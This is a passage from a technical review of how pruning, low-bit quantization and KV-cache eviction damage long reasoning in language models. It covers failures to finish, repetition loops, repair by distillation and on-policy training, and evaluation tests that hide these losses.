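| 10% | 93.3% | 1.3% | 5.4% | 94.5% |
| 50% | 91.7% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 95.3% |
| 60% | 77.8% | 16.8% | 5.4% | 93.5% |
| 70% | 25.6% | 67.5% | 7.0% | 78.6% |

Between 50% and 60% sparsity, the share of unfinished answers more than quadrupled, while the share of wrong answers barely changed. Pruning may cause few of the wrong answers, since they were just as common at 10% sparsity. These models sample their tokens, so the original model would also get some of the same problems wrong on a second attempt.

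The pattern is weaker on harder tests. On AIME 2025, the same increase in sparsity raised unfinished answers from 18% to 28%, but it also raised finished wrong answers by the same amount. Accuracy among finished answers fell from 78% to 62% on AIME 2025 and from 73% to 48% on LiveCodeBench.

High accuracy among finished answers is also weaker evidence of intact reasoning than it seems, because a damaged model is more likely to finish the easy problems. As pruning gets heavier, a larger share of the finished answers are to easy problems, which would keep accuracy up even if the model reasons less well.

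Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether pruning had destroyed the model's ability to end its reasoning. A reasoning model writes a special marker between its trace and its final answer. The researchers fed correct traces from the original model to the pruned model under teacher forcing, and measured the probability that the pruned model assigned to the marker at the point where the original had written it.

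| Sparsity | 7B model, AIME 2025 | 7B model, MATH-500 | 14B model, AIME 2025 | 14B model, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.998 |
| 60% | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.854 | 0.907 |
| 70% | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.073 | 0.130 |

At 60% sparsity, the marker was nearly always the most probable token at the right place, and its probability elsewhere in the trace was close to zero. The researchers conclude that the moderately pruned model can still identify where to stop but fails to reach that point.

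Like every teacher-forced test, this kind of replay doesn't require the model to reach the ending through its own writing, so the result can be a poor guide to actual behaviour. At 70% sparsity, another of the models, OpenThinker3-7B, still gave the marker a probability of 0.58 on replayed MATH-500 traces. When it wrote its own traces, it failed to finish 99% of the problems that the original model had solved.

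The researchers also tested whether compression made repetition more likely. At places where the original model had paused with a word such as "wait" and then moved on, they compared the probabilities, over the next 32 tokens, of moving on and of repeating the previous paragraph. For the original 7-billion-parameter model on AIME, moving on was typically about 4 million times as probable as repeating. The ratio fell to about 15,000 at 60% sparsity and about 150 at 70%. Repetition was still improbable at any one point, but a long trace contains many such points.

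The pruned models then continued the original model's traces freely. A paragraph counted as a repeat if it shared at least half of its eight-word sequences with an earlier one. At 60% sparsity, 6.4% of new paragraphs were followed by a repeat, compared with 2.6% for the original. After one repeat, the chance of another was 33%, up from 3%.

If those rates held throughout a trace, repeats would come in runs of about 1.5 paragraphs and make up about 9% of the text. That is too little to fill an unfinished trace of 16,384 tokens. Many of these outputs probably repeat the same reasoning in different words or loop within a single paragraph, and this measure would miss both.

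### Two-bit models that repeat themselves

Loops are much more common with 2-bit weights. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) compressed Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B to 2 bits and let them generate up to 32,000 tokens. They recorded a loop when a 20-token sequence appeared at least four times within the latest 1,024 tokens.

| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
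|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 92.4% | 93.0% |
| 2-bit accuracy | 17.2% | 65.0% |
| 2-bit outputs with a loop | 90.2% | 18.0% |
| 2-bit outputs that used the whole budget | 93.4% | 13.2% |
| Average length at 2 bits (tokens) | 28,814 | 7,325 |

The smaller model ended its reasoning properly in 23.6% of outputs, but 93.4% of outputs used the whole budget. So at least 17% of outputs ended the reasoning and then ran on in the final answer until the budget ran out. A test that checks only whether the reasoning ended would miss these failures.

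Alimaskina and colleagues divide looped outputs into two types. In a path-finding failure, the model starts to loop before giving an answer that the software can read. In a commitment failure, it gives a readable answer, which may be wrong, and then loops. Both types became more common at 2 bits.

The 2-bit models also made errors without looping. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about pronouns, compressing Qwen3-32B to 2 bits lowered its accuracy from 88.5% to 77.5%, although the compressed model ended its reasoning normally in 98% of outputs.

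Their recovery method detects loops as the model writes. If the model has already given an answer when a loop begins, the method returns that answer. If not, the original model solves the problem again from the start. On MATH-500 this raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 17.2% to 74.2%, but the original model produced many of those answers, so the increase isn't strong evidence that the compressed model had them all along. In the three worst combinations of model and benchmark, including this one, the researchers attribute most of the reduction in output length to these reruns. The whole procedure was then only about 9% faster than using the original model, even with one request at a time.

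The results for the 2-bit Qwen3-32B are easier to interpret because it was less damaged. Loop detection, including reruns by the original model, raised its MATH-500 score by 8.2 points. A short plan written by the original model raised the score by 15.6 points without loop detection, and the two together brought it to 87.2%. A plan should not have helped so much if the 2-bit model had only been failing to stop, so it seems to have had trouble finding the solution as well.

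Loop detection still saves time. In eight combinations of model and benchmark where the traces were unstable but the model was still partly useful, the 2-bit models took more than four times as long as the originals because they wrote much more. With loop detection, they were about twice as fast as the originals. These results come from one run per setting, and the decoding method affects them. Under greedy decoding, 28.8% of Qwen3-32B's 2-bit outputs on MATH-500 looped, compared with 18.0% under sampling.

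### Can these models still reason?

All three studies rely partly on finding answers inside traces. At 60% sparsity, Nguyen and colleagues found the correct answer in 41.4% of their 7-billion-parameter model's unfinished MATH-500 traces, and in 39.2% of the 14-billion version's. The answer typically first appeared about 2,000 tokens in, so the model kept writing for roughly 14,000 more.

The researchers' software counted an answer as present if it appeared in a box, after the words "the answer is", or in a sentence with a concluding word such as "so" or "thus". If the correct answer is 12, the sentence "so x = 12" counts, even when x is only an intermediate step. To check the rule, the researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judge 250 traces, with instructions to ignore intermediate steps and rejected candidates. It agreed with the software on 96% of them, so coincidental matches probably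 don't explain most of the cases. But the sample seems to have included finished traces, which are easy to judge when they end in the right answer.

Even a clearly stated answer may be a guess that the model has not yet justified. In normal use, nobody knows which answer in a trace is correct, so a correct answer that the model states early and later replaces would be hard to recover.

By the same count, about 59% of the unfinished traces did not contain the correct answer. Nguyen and colleagues estimated how the models would score if every unfinished trace that did contain it counted as right. At 60% sparsity, the 7-billion-parameter model would rise from 70.2% to 75.2%, recovering about a third of the accuracy it had lost from the original's 85.1%. The 14-billion-parameter model would recover only 2.4 of its 20.8 lost points.

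These estimates may be too low, because they don't match the 41.4% and 39.2% above. Applied to all unfinished traces, those shares would add about 9 and 8 points. The lower estimates may count only explicit statements such as "the answer is". By the higher estimates, failing to stop could explain about 60% of the smaller model's loss and 37% of the larger one's.

Two experiments tested more directly whether the pruned model could give these answers. The simpler one cut the trace off at a fixed length and made the model answer at once. The other used steering, which changes the model's activations while it writes. Nguyen and colleagues took solutions by the original model that had already stated the right answer, and had a pruned model continue each one many times. They then computed the difference between the average activations of the continuations that finished and those that didn't. Adding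 a multiple of this difference at one layer, at every token, pushes the model toward finishing. The mathematics problems they used to compute it were not in any of the tests.

| 7-billion-parameter Qwen model | MATH-500, two hardest levels | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1% | 42.5% | 59.2% |
| 60% sparsity | 70.2% | 22.5% | 14.7% |
| 60% sparsity, forced to answer | 75.0% | 22.5% | 16.3% |
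| 60% sparsity, steered | 73.7% | 22.5% | 19.5% |

On MATH-500, forcing an answer recovered 4.8 of the 14.9 lost points, close to what the researchers estimated could be recovered. On AIME, forcing an answer recovered nothing, and steering raised the share of outputs that finished from 43% to 54% without raising the score. On LiveCodeBench, steering recovered about a tenth of the loss and forcing an answer recovered even less, though a cut-off at 8,192 tokens may have interrupted some useful reasoning.

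Steering seems to act specifically on stopping. At 60% sparsity, it turned between 26% and 44% of the unfinished MATH-500 outputs into correct ones, depending on the model. Part of that is luck, since rerunning the pruned models with a different random seed fixed 17%. For outputs that had finished with a wrong answer, steering fixed 31% and a rerun fixed 32%, so steering had no effect on wrong reasoning.

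Retraining the remaining weights recovered much more on programming, raising the pruned model's LiveCodeBench score from 14.7% to 33.4%. This suggests that pruning had removed ability that no change to when the model stops could restore. But the training data came from a larger model, so the pruned model may have learned something new from it.

A larger token budget also helped little. Nguyen and colleagues let unfinished AIME traces continue from 16,384 tokens to 65,536. For the 7-billion-parameter model at 50% sparsity, 36 of 51 traces then finished, but only two gave the right answer. At 60% sparsity, 10 of 68 finished, all with wrong answers.

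The researchers take this as evidence that the budget was not the real problem. It also suggests that stopping alone was not enough, because 34 of the 36 traces that did stop at 50% sparsity were wrong. The original model behaved similarly. With the larger budget, 20 of its 24 unfinished traces ended, all with wrong answers. On AIME, models seem to run out of tokens mostly when a problem is too hard for them, whether or not they are compressed. Alimaskina and colleagues saw something similar on GPQA-Diamond, where raising the budget from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens helped the original Qwen3-32B but only made the 2-bit version write more.

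The best evidence for a genuine stopping failure comes from the continuations that Nguyen and colleagues generated for steering. The pruned model continued text that the original model had written and that already contained the correct answer, so weak reasoning about the problem can't easily explain a failure to finish. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter model still failed to finish 2% of these continuations at 50% sparsity, 15% at 60% and 65% at 70%. The 14-billion-parameter model failed to finish 8% at 60% sparsity and 54% at 70%.

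How much of the damage comes from the model failing to stop therefore depends on how severe the compression is. Under mild compression, this failure may contribute almost nothing. Alimaskina and colleagues also ran Qwen3-8B in the 4-bit NVFP4 format, and its average accuracy fell from 84.8% to 80.9%. The model ended its reasoning normally in every trace, so nearly all the lost accuracy must have come from ordinary wrong answers.

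At 70% sparsity, the model loses both abilities. The marker that ends the reasoning had been the most probable token in the replay test, but its probability fell to about 4% in the 7-billion-parameter model. Forcing this model to answer at 8,192 tokens raised its MATH-500 score from 21.9% to 43.3%, so it was still reaching a fair number of right answers that it failed to deliver. Even then, it scored only half as high as the original model. On LiveCodeBench, none of its outputs finished, and forcing it to answer left its score at zero.

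## Can a repaired model pass short tests and still fail long ones?

A repaired model can pass short tests and still fail long ones, at least after severe compression. Developers often repair a compressed model by training it further on text it did not write. This can restore most of its multiple-choice score while nearly all its longer answers still run out of tokens. Training the model on its own text repairs more of the damage, though rarely all of it. At 4 bits the problem is much smaller, and training on text the model did not write has restored most of the lost accuracy on competition mathematics.

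### Repair on fixed text

The usual repair is distillation, which trains the compressed model to match the original's next-token probabilities. Chen and colleagues tested what it restores in Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They made two quantized versions of each model, one averaging 2.79 bits per weight and the other 1.88. In the 2.79-bit versions, half the rows of weights use 4 bits per weight. The rest use about 1.58 bits (log₂ 3) per weight, because each weight can take only three values. In the 1.88-bit versions, only one row in eight uses 4 bits per weight.

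After plain rounding to these sizes, none of the models solved any problems on five benchmarks that require a written answer. Chen and colleagues then distilled them on a general collection of instructions and answers, in passages of up to 1,024 tokens. The table gives average retention over the six versions. The last column shows the effect of further training on the models' own text, described below.

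| Benchmark | Original's average output (tokens) | Retention after fixed text | Retention after own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine short question sets | none (option scoring) | 86% | 91% |
| GSM8K | about 130 | 56% | 84% |
| MBPP (short programs) | about 130 | 59% | 86% |
| MATH-500 | about 410 | 27% | 67% |
| AMC23 (competition mathematics) | about 3,200 | 16% | 45% |

The short tests were misleading for the 0.6-billion-parameter model at 2.79 bits. After distillation, it averaged 43.4% on the nine short sets, close to the original's 46.1%. But on 200 MATH-500 problems, 95% of its solutions used up the token budget, compared with 27% of the original's, and 70% ended in repeated phrases, compared with 12% of the original's. On GSM8K, where solutions are shorter, 32% of its outputs used up the budget, compared with 5% of the original's.

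The 86% in the table overstates how much short-form ability the repair restored. Before distillation, the models could not solve a single written problem, yet they averaged about 35% on the short sets, roughly what guessing would score. Counting only the points above that level, distillation restored about 60% of the original models' ability, which is close to the figures for GSM8K and MBPP. A gap remains between those tests and the two longest, MATH-500 and AMC23. The longest two are also harder, but the unfinished and repetitive outputs are direct evidence that the models have trouble writing at length.

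Chen and colleagues found a similar gap with other compression methods. At 2.79 bits, the best competing method kept 93% of the 1.7-billion-parameter model's short-test score but 58% of its MATH-500 score. At about 2 bits, methods that did not use distillation kept 67% to 80% of the short-test score but at most 9% of the GSM8K score. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge survived. That is doubtful for the weakest method, because guessing would have kept about 65% of the short-test score.

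### Training on the model's own text

Fixed-text distillation doesn't train the compressed model to continue after its own mistakes. If the model would write 86 instead of 84, as in the earlier pencil example, training makes 84 more probable but then supplies 84, so the model isn't trained to continue from 86. Chen and colleagues therefore added a stage called on-policy distillation, in which the compressed model writes its own solutions and the original model supplies probabilities for each next token.

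With *p* for the original model's probabilities and *q* for the compressed model's, as before, the two training objectives are:

fixed-text loss = Σ KL( p(· | x, y_<t) ‖ q(· | x, y_<t) ), where *y* is a reference answer to prompt *x*

own-text loss = Σ KL( q(· | x, ŷ_<t) ‖ p(· | x, ŷ_<t) ), where **q** wrote *ŷ*

Each sum runs over the positions *t* in the answer. The order of *p* and *q* matters because KL divergence weights each token by its probability under whichever model comes first. The fixed-text loss is large when the compressed model gives little probability to a token that is likely under the original model. The own-text loss is large when the compressed model gives high probability to a token that is unlikely under the original, such as the start of another repetition. Chen and colleagues also added a reward for solutions with the right final answer and for programs that passed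 their tests.

Own-text training might have helped only because it was extra training, or because it used mathematics and programming problems. To check, Chen and colleagues continued fixed-text distillation from the same starting models, on the same problems and for the same number of training steps. The original-precision teacher wrote the reference solutions. These are the MATH-500 scores:

| Model | Bits per weight | Start | More fixed text | Own text | Original |
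|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2.79 | 10.0% | 15.6% | 24.2% | 27.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.88 | 2.6% | 8.2% | 15.0% | 27.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.79 | 20.6% | 23.2% | 45.6% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.88 | 8.4% | 15.8% | 24.2% | 54.4% |

Own-text training also scored higher in every comparison on GSM8K and two programming benchmarks. Models given three times as many fixed-text steps in mathematics still scored 9 to 18 points lower on GSM8K. An own-text step takes more computing time because it includes generating solutions, but the own-text stage took much less time overall than the initial repair. For the 4-billion-parameter model at 1.88 bits, it took 57 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor), compared with 820 for the fixed-text stage. The fixed-text stage was still necessary because the teacher cannot usefully correct a model that writes nonsense.

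Besides changing the source of the text, the comparison reverses the KL divergence and adds the reward, so some of the gain could come from either. Chen and colleagues report that the reward term made up very little of the total loss. But that term depends on how each solution compares with other attempts at the same problem, so its average stays near zero even when it changes the model considerably. A run without the reward would be a clearer test.

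Some of the recovery may also be new learning. The own-text stage used training problems from GSM8K, MATH and MBPP. The smallest model learned from the 1.7-billion-parameter original because its own original was too weak to teach it much. After this training, its 2.79-bit version scored 43.1% on GSM8K, slightly above its original's 41.6%.

A recovered score can also hide unfinished outputs. The same model regained most of its MATH-500 accuracy, and the share of its outputs that ended in repetition fell from 70% to 17%. But 53% of its outputs still used up the token budget, almost twice the original model's rate.

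The benefit also varied by model. Falcon3-1B kept 70% of its MATH-500 score at 2.79 bits after fixed-text distillation, and own-text training raised that only to 83%. Its AMC23 score fell from 5.0% to 2.5%, but the original model scored only 6.25%, which left little room to measure a change.

All four models are small, and few developers would compress a model below 3 bits. Chen and colleagues also ran them with thinking switched off, so the original models' MATH-500 solutions were typically only about 410 tokens long. The experiment shows that short tests can miss a failure to finish even at that length, but not how much damage a mildly compressed model would have after 20,000 tokens of reasoning.

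### The same problem after pruning

Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ReCal*, studied a larger model, Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched on. They removed about a quarter of its parameters with structured pruning, then repaired it by training it first on fixed answers written by the original model and then on the original's feedback on the pruned model's text. The table shows the repaired model's average score on three years of AIME problems and its score on IFBench, which checks whether answers follow instructions such as formatting rules. The ReCal method is their variant of Wanda.

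| Pruning method | AIME, before repair | AIME, after repair | IFBench, before repair | IFBench, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Pruner | 0.1% | 12.4% | 16.0% | 22.4% |
| Minitron | 0.0% | 14.0% | 16.9% | 21.2% |
| FLAP | 0.0% | 29.0% | 16.3% | 20.1% |
| Wanda | 2.2% | 41.7% | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Wanda with ReCal | 25.7% | 48.5% | 20.1% | 18.3% |
| Original model | 61.4% | | 23.0% | |

After repair, the five methods rank in exactly opposite orders on IFBench and AIME. A developer who chose by IFBench would pick LLM-Pruner, which scores within a point of the original model on that benchmark but has lost four-fifths of its AIME score. Even before repair, models that solved almost no AIME problems kept at least 70% of their IFBench scores. The exact reversal is partly chance, since the IFBench scores are close together and the order was not reversed in a second model with 4 billion parameters.

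These results also show that own-text training repairs only part of the damage. In the model pruned with Wanda, learning from fixed answers raised the AIME score from 2.2% to 36.8%, and own-text training added only another 4.9 points. Many outputs still reached the length limit. Jiang and colleagues point to a weakness in the method. When the pruned model has started to repeat itself, the original model may also predict more repetition, because that is a likely continuation of the text so far. Their predictions then match, so the training loss is low and the pruned model learns little about how to stop repeating itself.

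The damage that remained after repair was concentrated in a small share of tokens. Jiang and colleagues measured KL divergence on solutions written by the original model and found that a fifth of the tokens accounted for about 82% of the damage from pruning. After both stages of repair, the same tokens still accounted for 69% of the remaining damage. An average over the whole text could therefore improve a lot while the worst predictions stayed poor.

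### Choosing what pruning preserves

A developer can also reduce the damage before any repair by choosing different calibration text. SparseGPT tries to keep this error small in each layer:

layer error = ‖ W X − Ŵ X ‖²

*W* is the layer's original weights, *Ŵ* its pruned weights, and *X* its inputs when the original model processes the calibration text. If that text contains no reasoning, nothing in the method directly favors preserving what the layer does during reasoning.

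Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of calibration text in *Reasoning Models Can Be Accurately Pruned via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, using a million tokens of each. The first was ordinary web text, the second was mathematics or programming problems without solutions, and the third was those problems with up to 8,192 tokens of the original model's reasoning on each. They did no retraining. The table shows accuracy at 50% sparsity, with the time for the whole test in brackets. The first two rows are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs.

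| Model and test | Original | Web text | Problems only | Problems and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, MATH-500 | 83.2% (23 min) | 35.6% (157 min) | 49.6% (155 min) | 66.4% (57 min) |
| Qwen 7B, MATH-500 | 93.6% (23 min) | 74.4% (135 min) | 81.2% (116 min) | 90.0% (35 min) |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 63.3% (12 min) | 3.3% (37 min) | 30.0% (26 min) | 50.0% (17 min) |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2025 | 66.7% (14 min) | 30.0% (23 min) | 43.3% (20 min) | 60.0% (17 min) |

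When calibrated on web text, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 19 points on MATH-500 and took nearly six times as long as the original. When calibrated on reasoning traces, it lost less than 4 points and took about 1.5 times as long. Lucas and colleagues attribute the extra time to longer traces. The AIME figures are less precise because they come from one attempt at each of 30 problems, but the fall from 19 correct answers to one after calibration on web text is too large to be noise.

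The choice of calibration data mattered less below 50% sparsity. At 30%, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.4% with web text and 93.4% with reasoning traces. The 50% result for Qwen3-8B calibrated on problems only is best ignored, because its published MATH-500 accuracy and running time are identical to those for Qwen3-1.7B, which suggests a copying error.

A further experiment shows why the calibration text matters. Lucas and colleagues took the original 7-billion-parameter model's solutions to new problems, ran them through two pruned copies, and compared the last layer's values with the original's at each token. The copy calibrated on problems alone was slightly more accurate on the problem's tokens, but the copy calibrated on reasoning was more accurate on nearly all of the much longer solution. A test that only requires a model to read the question would therefore tend to favour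 the copy that is worse at reasoning.

Whether the calibration text contains reasoning seems to matter more than which model wrote it. Pruning the 7-billion-parameter model to 50% sparsity with a 14-billion-parameter model's traces gave a MATH-500 score of 87.6%, compared with 90.0% with its own traces. At 40% sparsity, the larger model's traces did slightly better. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

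A pruned model calibrated on reasoning can still lose accuracy on the longest problems. In their work on long–short contrastive pruning, Jing and colleagues used this calibration to remove 20% of the weights in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's main layers, then sorted the MATH-500 problems by how long models normally took to solve them. The pruned model lost only 3.1 points of accuracy overall, but it lost 10.5 points on the longest 20% of problems, compared with 3.2 on the next 30% and none on the shorter half.

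The contrastive method is meant to remove the cause of the extra length. It compares long and short correct solutions to the same problem and preferentially removes neurons (single units within a layer) that are more active in the long ones. Used alone, it left trace length and accuracy almost unchanged on AIME, where the damage was worst. It helped more when followed by training the model to prefer short correct solutions to failed or longer ones. The model then used 10% fewer thinking tokens on AIME and 22% fewer on GSM8K than a model pruned without the contrastive method and trained the same way, with accuracy within half a point.

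That training also shows that repair can raise scores on long tests while lowering them on short ones. In the model pruned without the contrastive method, the training raised average AIME accuracy from 35.5% to 39.6% but lowered GSM8K accuracy from 85.7% to 81.9%. It counted solutions that ran out of tokens as failures, which may be why it helped on problems that need long solutions. These results come from one model and one training run per setting.

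### Fixed text can be enough at 4 bits

The strongest evidence that training on fixed text can repair long reasoning comes from NVIDIA's *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues, 2026), which compares two ways to repair reasoning models stored in the 4-bit NVFP4 format. Ordinary quantization-aware training teaches the model to predict the next token of a training text, while distillation teaches it to match the original model's probabilities on that text. Both methods used fixed text. Each AIME 2025 score below is an average over 48 attempts per problem.

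| Model | Original | 4-bit, no repair | Ordinary training | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Nemotron Super V1 (49B) | 46.0% | 32.3% | 41.5% | 45.6% |
| Nemotron Nano V2 (9B) | 71.1% | 69.8% | 67.1% | 71.5% |
| AceReason Nemotron 1.1 (7B) | 63.5% | 58.7% | 46.1% | 62.0% |

Distillation recovered most or all of the lost accuracy in each model. For AceReason, programming text alone worked as well on AIME 2025 as a mixture of mathematics and programming. The scores may be slightly too high, because Xin and colleagues used benchmark results to help choose among ten saved versions of each repaired model.

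Fixed text probably worked so much better here than in the experiments by Chen and colleagues for two reasons. A 4-bit model stays closer to the original, so the text it generates probably looks more like the training text. Xin and colleagues also kept passage lengths close to those of the models' earlier training, while Chen and colleagues' initial repair used passages of at most 1,024 tokens.

A model repaired with ordinary training can pass a test that doesn't require it to generate text and still fail a long one. Ordinary training brought the 49-billion-parameter model's average prediction error on held-out text to 0.408, the same as the original's, while distillation brought it to 0.416. Ordinary training was therefore the better repair by perplexity, but the model it produced scored four points lower on AIME than the distilled one. KL divergence ranked the two repairs correctly, at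 0.311 for ordinary training and 0.004 for distillation. In AceReason, ordinary training did more harm than quantization had, probably because the training text came from a stage before reinforcement learning and taught the model to write as it had then.

### Why developers quantize during training

Some developers now include quantization in the later stages of training instead of repairing the model afterwards. When Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, released K2 Thinking in 2025, it said that quantization often causes a large loss of performance in thinking models because they generate so much text. Moonshot therefore trained the model with simulated 4-bit rounding in its expert layers, where only some groups of weights are active for each token. This roughly doubled generation speed.

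Moonshot reports every benchmark score at 4 bits, with up to 96,000 thinking tokens on AIME and 128,000 on LiveCodeBench. Those scores describe the model that people use, on tasks that need long outputs. But the announcement gives no 16-bit scores, so we can't tell from it how much accuracy the training saved.

In a smaller experiment, *QATFactory* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base by reinforcement learning. The model averaged 52.1% on five mathematics benchmarks at 16 bits and 48.1% after plain rounding to NVFP4. When the rounding was part of the reinforcement learning, the 4-bit model scored 50.8%, so this training avoided about two-thirds of the loss. A better rounding method might also have reduced the loss.

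Reinforcement learning already trains a model on its own text. If the 4-bit version generates that text, the model trains under the conditions it will meet in use, much as in on-policy distillation. LMSYS's *Squeezing 1TB Model Rollout into a Single H200* (2026) describes an open reproduction of Moonshot's approach and tests what happens when only generation or only training uses rounding. When the model generated text at 4 bits but trained without simulated rounding, the gap between its probabilities in generation and in training grew as training went on. The gap was also large when the model trained with simulated rounding but generated text without it, because the weights had adapted to rounding that was no longer there. With rounding in both, the gap stayed close to the 16-bit level, and AIME 2024 scores followed those of 16-bit training.

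DeepSeek follows the same practice, but *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives faster generation and lower memory traffic as the purpose of its 4-bit training and does not mention damage to long outputs. During reinforcement learning, the model generates text with real 4-bit weights, so that it behaves as it will after release.

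## Does compressing the memory of earlier tokens cause the same hidden loss?

Compressing the KV cache, the model's memory of earlier tokens, can cause the same hidden loss. Storing the cache with 4 bits per number does little visible harm, but storing it with 2 bits or deleting most of its tokens can lower accuracy and lengthen the reasoning trace. Developers can miss this because they often test cache compression on long prompts with short answers, where the software may compress the cache only once. During long reasoning, it may do so hundreds of times before the model answers.

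### Long input and long output

A typical long-input test gives the model a document of many thousands of tokens and a question about it. The model processes the whole prompt in parallel during a stage called prefill. The software then compresses the cache, and the model writes a short answer.

A reasoning model may write a 20,000-token trace from a 200-token prompt, so nearly all of the cache holds the model's own text. The software has to compress the cache while the model is still writing, without knowing which tokens the model will need later. The keys and values of each new token also depend on the compressed cache, so an error at one step carries over into the entries that later steps read.

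*KVarN* (Muller, Bich and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this second source of error. The model reads a fixed text in blocks, and the software quantizes the cache after each one, so the model processes every later block with a quantized cache. In Qwen3-4B, errors built up as the text grew. A test that quantizes the cache only once would miss this buildup. But the new test still uses teacher forcing, so it may understate the harm.

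### Choosing which tokens to forget

For each new token, the model compares a query (a list of numbers) with the stored key of every earlier token. This gives each earlier token an attention weight, and the weights add up to 1. The model then uses these weights to average the stored values. Each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel, and each head's cache can keep different tokens.

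Eviction keeps the cache near a fixed size by deleting entries. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Random Attention*, put the main rules in a common notation, where α_i(t) is the attention weight that the token at step *t* gives to earlier token *i*:

- StreamingLLM uses recency. It keeps the first few tokens and the latest ones, with no score.
- H2O uses accumulated attention: score = Σ α_i(t) over all steps since token *i* entered the cache.
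- SnapKV uses recent attention, the same sum over only the last few steps.
- R-KV also penalizes redundancy: score = λ × recent attention − (1 − λ) × similarity to the other cached keys, where λ sets the balance.

Suppose a problem asks for the total cost of 6 boxes of 14 pencils, and finding the price of one pencil takes a long calculation. At token 300 the model works out that there are 84 pencils. It spends the next 1,500 tokens on the price and then has to multiply it by 84. If the cache holds only the latest 512 tokens, it drops the 84 at about token 812, roughly 1,000 tokens before the model needs it.

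Accumulated attention might not keep the 84 in the cache either. If five tokens each gave the 84 a weight of 0.2, its score would be 1. A token in the price calculation that received a weight of 0.05 at each of 100 steps would score 5, so it would stay in the cache longer. Under recent attention, the 84 would score near zero. The redundancy rule might keep it, because its key differs from those in the price calculation.

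The 84 is still in the text, but the model can no longer access it. If the question is still in the cache, the model can calculate 6 × 14 again, which makes the trace longer. Otherwise it may write a wrong number. There would be no problem if the model had happened to repeat "84 pencils" at token 1,600.

Quantizing the cache avoids this kind of loss because it keeps an approximate entry for every token. But a quantized cache still grows as the trace gets longer, while eviction can keep memory use fixed.

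### Eviction under a short output limit

In *Hold Onto That Thought*, Liu and colleagues tested five eviction methods on eight benchmarks covering mathematics, logic, reading and common sense. They limited the cache to between 128 and 512 tokens. The table shows accuracy for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs.

| Method | GSM8K, 128 tokens | GSM8K, 512 tokens | MATH-500, 128 tokens | MATH-500, 512 tokens |
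|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapKV (adapted) | 72% | 72% | 42% | 41% |
| H2O | 37% | 61% | 20% | 36% |
| StreamingLLM | 6% | 56% | 3% | 29% |
| R-KV | 5% | 17% | 3% | 2% |
| KNorm (keeps keys with small values) | 0% | 28% | 0% | 6% |
| Full cache | 70% | 70% | 46% | 46% |

SnapKV originally compressed only the prompt, and Liu and colleagues extended it to the text the model generates. This version scored slightly higher than the full cache on GSM8K, but with a few hundred answers per score, a two-point gap could easily be chance. They also tested ShadowKV, which moves the cache out of the graphics processor's memory instead of deleting tokens. It scored 51% on GSM8K and 34% on MATH-500.

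The reasoning model scored only 70% on GSM8K even with a full cache, while the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 88%, probably because outputs were limited to 2,048 tokens. The test therefore measures how well a model reasons with both a small cache and a short output limit, so an eviction method that lengthens traces also loses points when they exceed the limit.

The token limit also hides most of the increase in output length. On MATH-500, the model averaged 1,727 tokens with a full cache and 2,001 with KNorm, which is close to the limit. In one KNorm output, the model kept redefining the values of stickers and buttons in a word problem and never reached an answer.

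Output length may also explain why eviction hurt the ordinary Llama model less. With StreamingLLM and a 512-token cache, its GSM8K score fell by one point, compared with 14 for the reasoning model. The ordinary model's solutions were probably short enough that StreamingLLM evicted few of their tokens.

Outputs this short also left little memory to save. In a test on GSM8K, eviction reduced peak memory from 14.88 GB to about 14.8 GB.

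### More room to write

Hwang, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression*, varied both the output limit and the amount of eviction on the same problems. They kept the whole prompt and evicted only the model's own text. These are MATH-500 scores for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's outputs, using SnapKV:

| Output limit (tokens) | Full cache | Cache halved | Cache 4 times smaller | Cache 12 times smaller |
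|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 81.6% | 80.6% | 77.2% | 64.8% |
| 4,096 | 84.0% | 83.1% | 78.4% | 60.2% |
| 8,192 | 84.2% | 83.3% | 78.0% | 58.8% |

Halving the cache lowered the score by about one point at every limit. With a cache 12 times smaller, the loss grew from 16.8 points to 25.4 as the limit rose. On AIME 2025, the longer limit raised the full-cache score by 10 points but the score with the smallest cache by only 2.2.

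The eviction rule made a large difference. Hwang and colleagues' own method estimates how much deleting each entry would change the model's next-token probabilities, and removes the entries with the least effect. With the smallest cache, it lost only 3.8 to 5.8 points on MATH-500 across two models and all three limits.

Two results in the table are puzzling. A higher limit should not remove answers the model has already given, yet the score with the smallest cache fell by six points. The full-cache score at 2,048 tokens is also far above the 47% that Liu and colleagues measured for the same model, benchmark and limit. Both results would make sense if the test software accepted answers from unfinished traces. This would raise scores at low limits, and a higher limit would give the model more time to abandon a correct answer. The growing loss is still evidence of harm, but forgotten tokens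 may not be its only cause.

### Evicting tokens at random

Wang and colleagues questioned whether eviction rules can identify the tokens that matter. They kept the whole prompt and evicted other tokens at random every 64 tokens, choosing separately in each attention head. They allowed up to 32,768 output tokens and set the cache to about a quarter of the usual trace length on most benchmarks. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, with the AIME problems of 2025 and 2026 combined.

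| Method | MATH-500 | MATH-500 trace (tokens) | AIME | AIME trace (tokens) |
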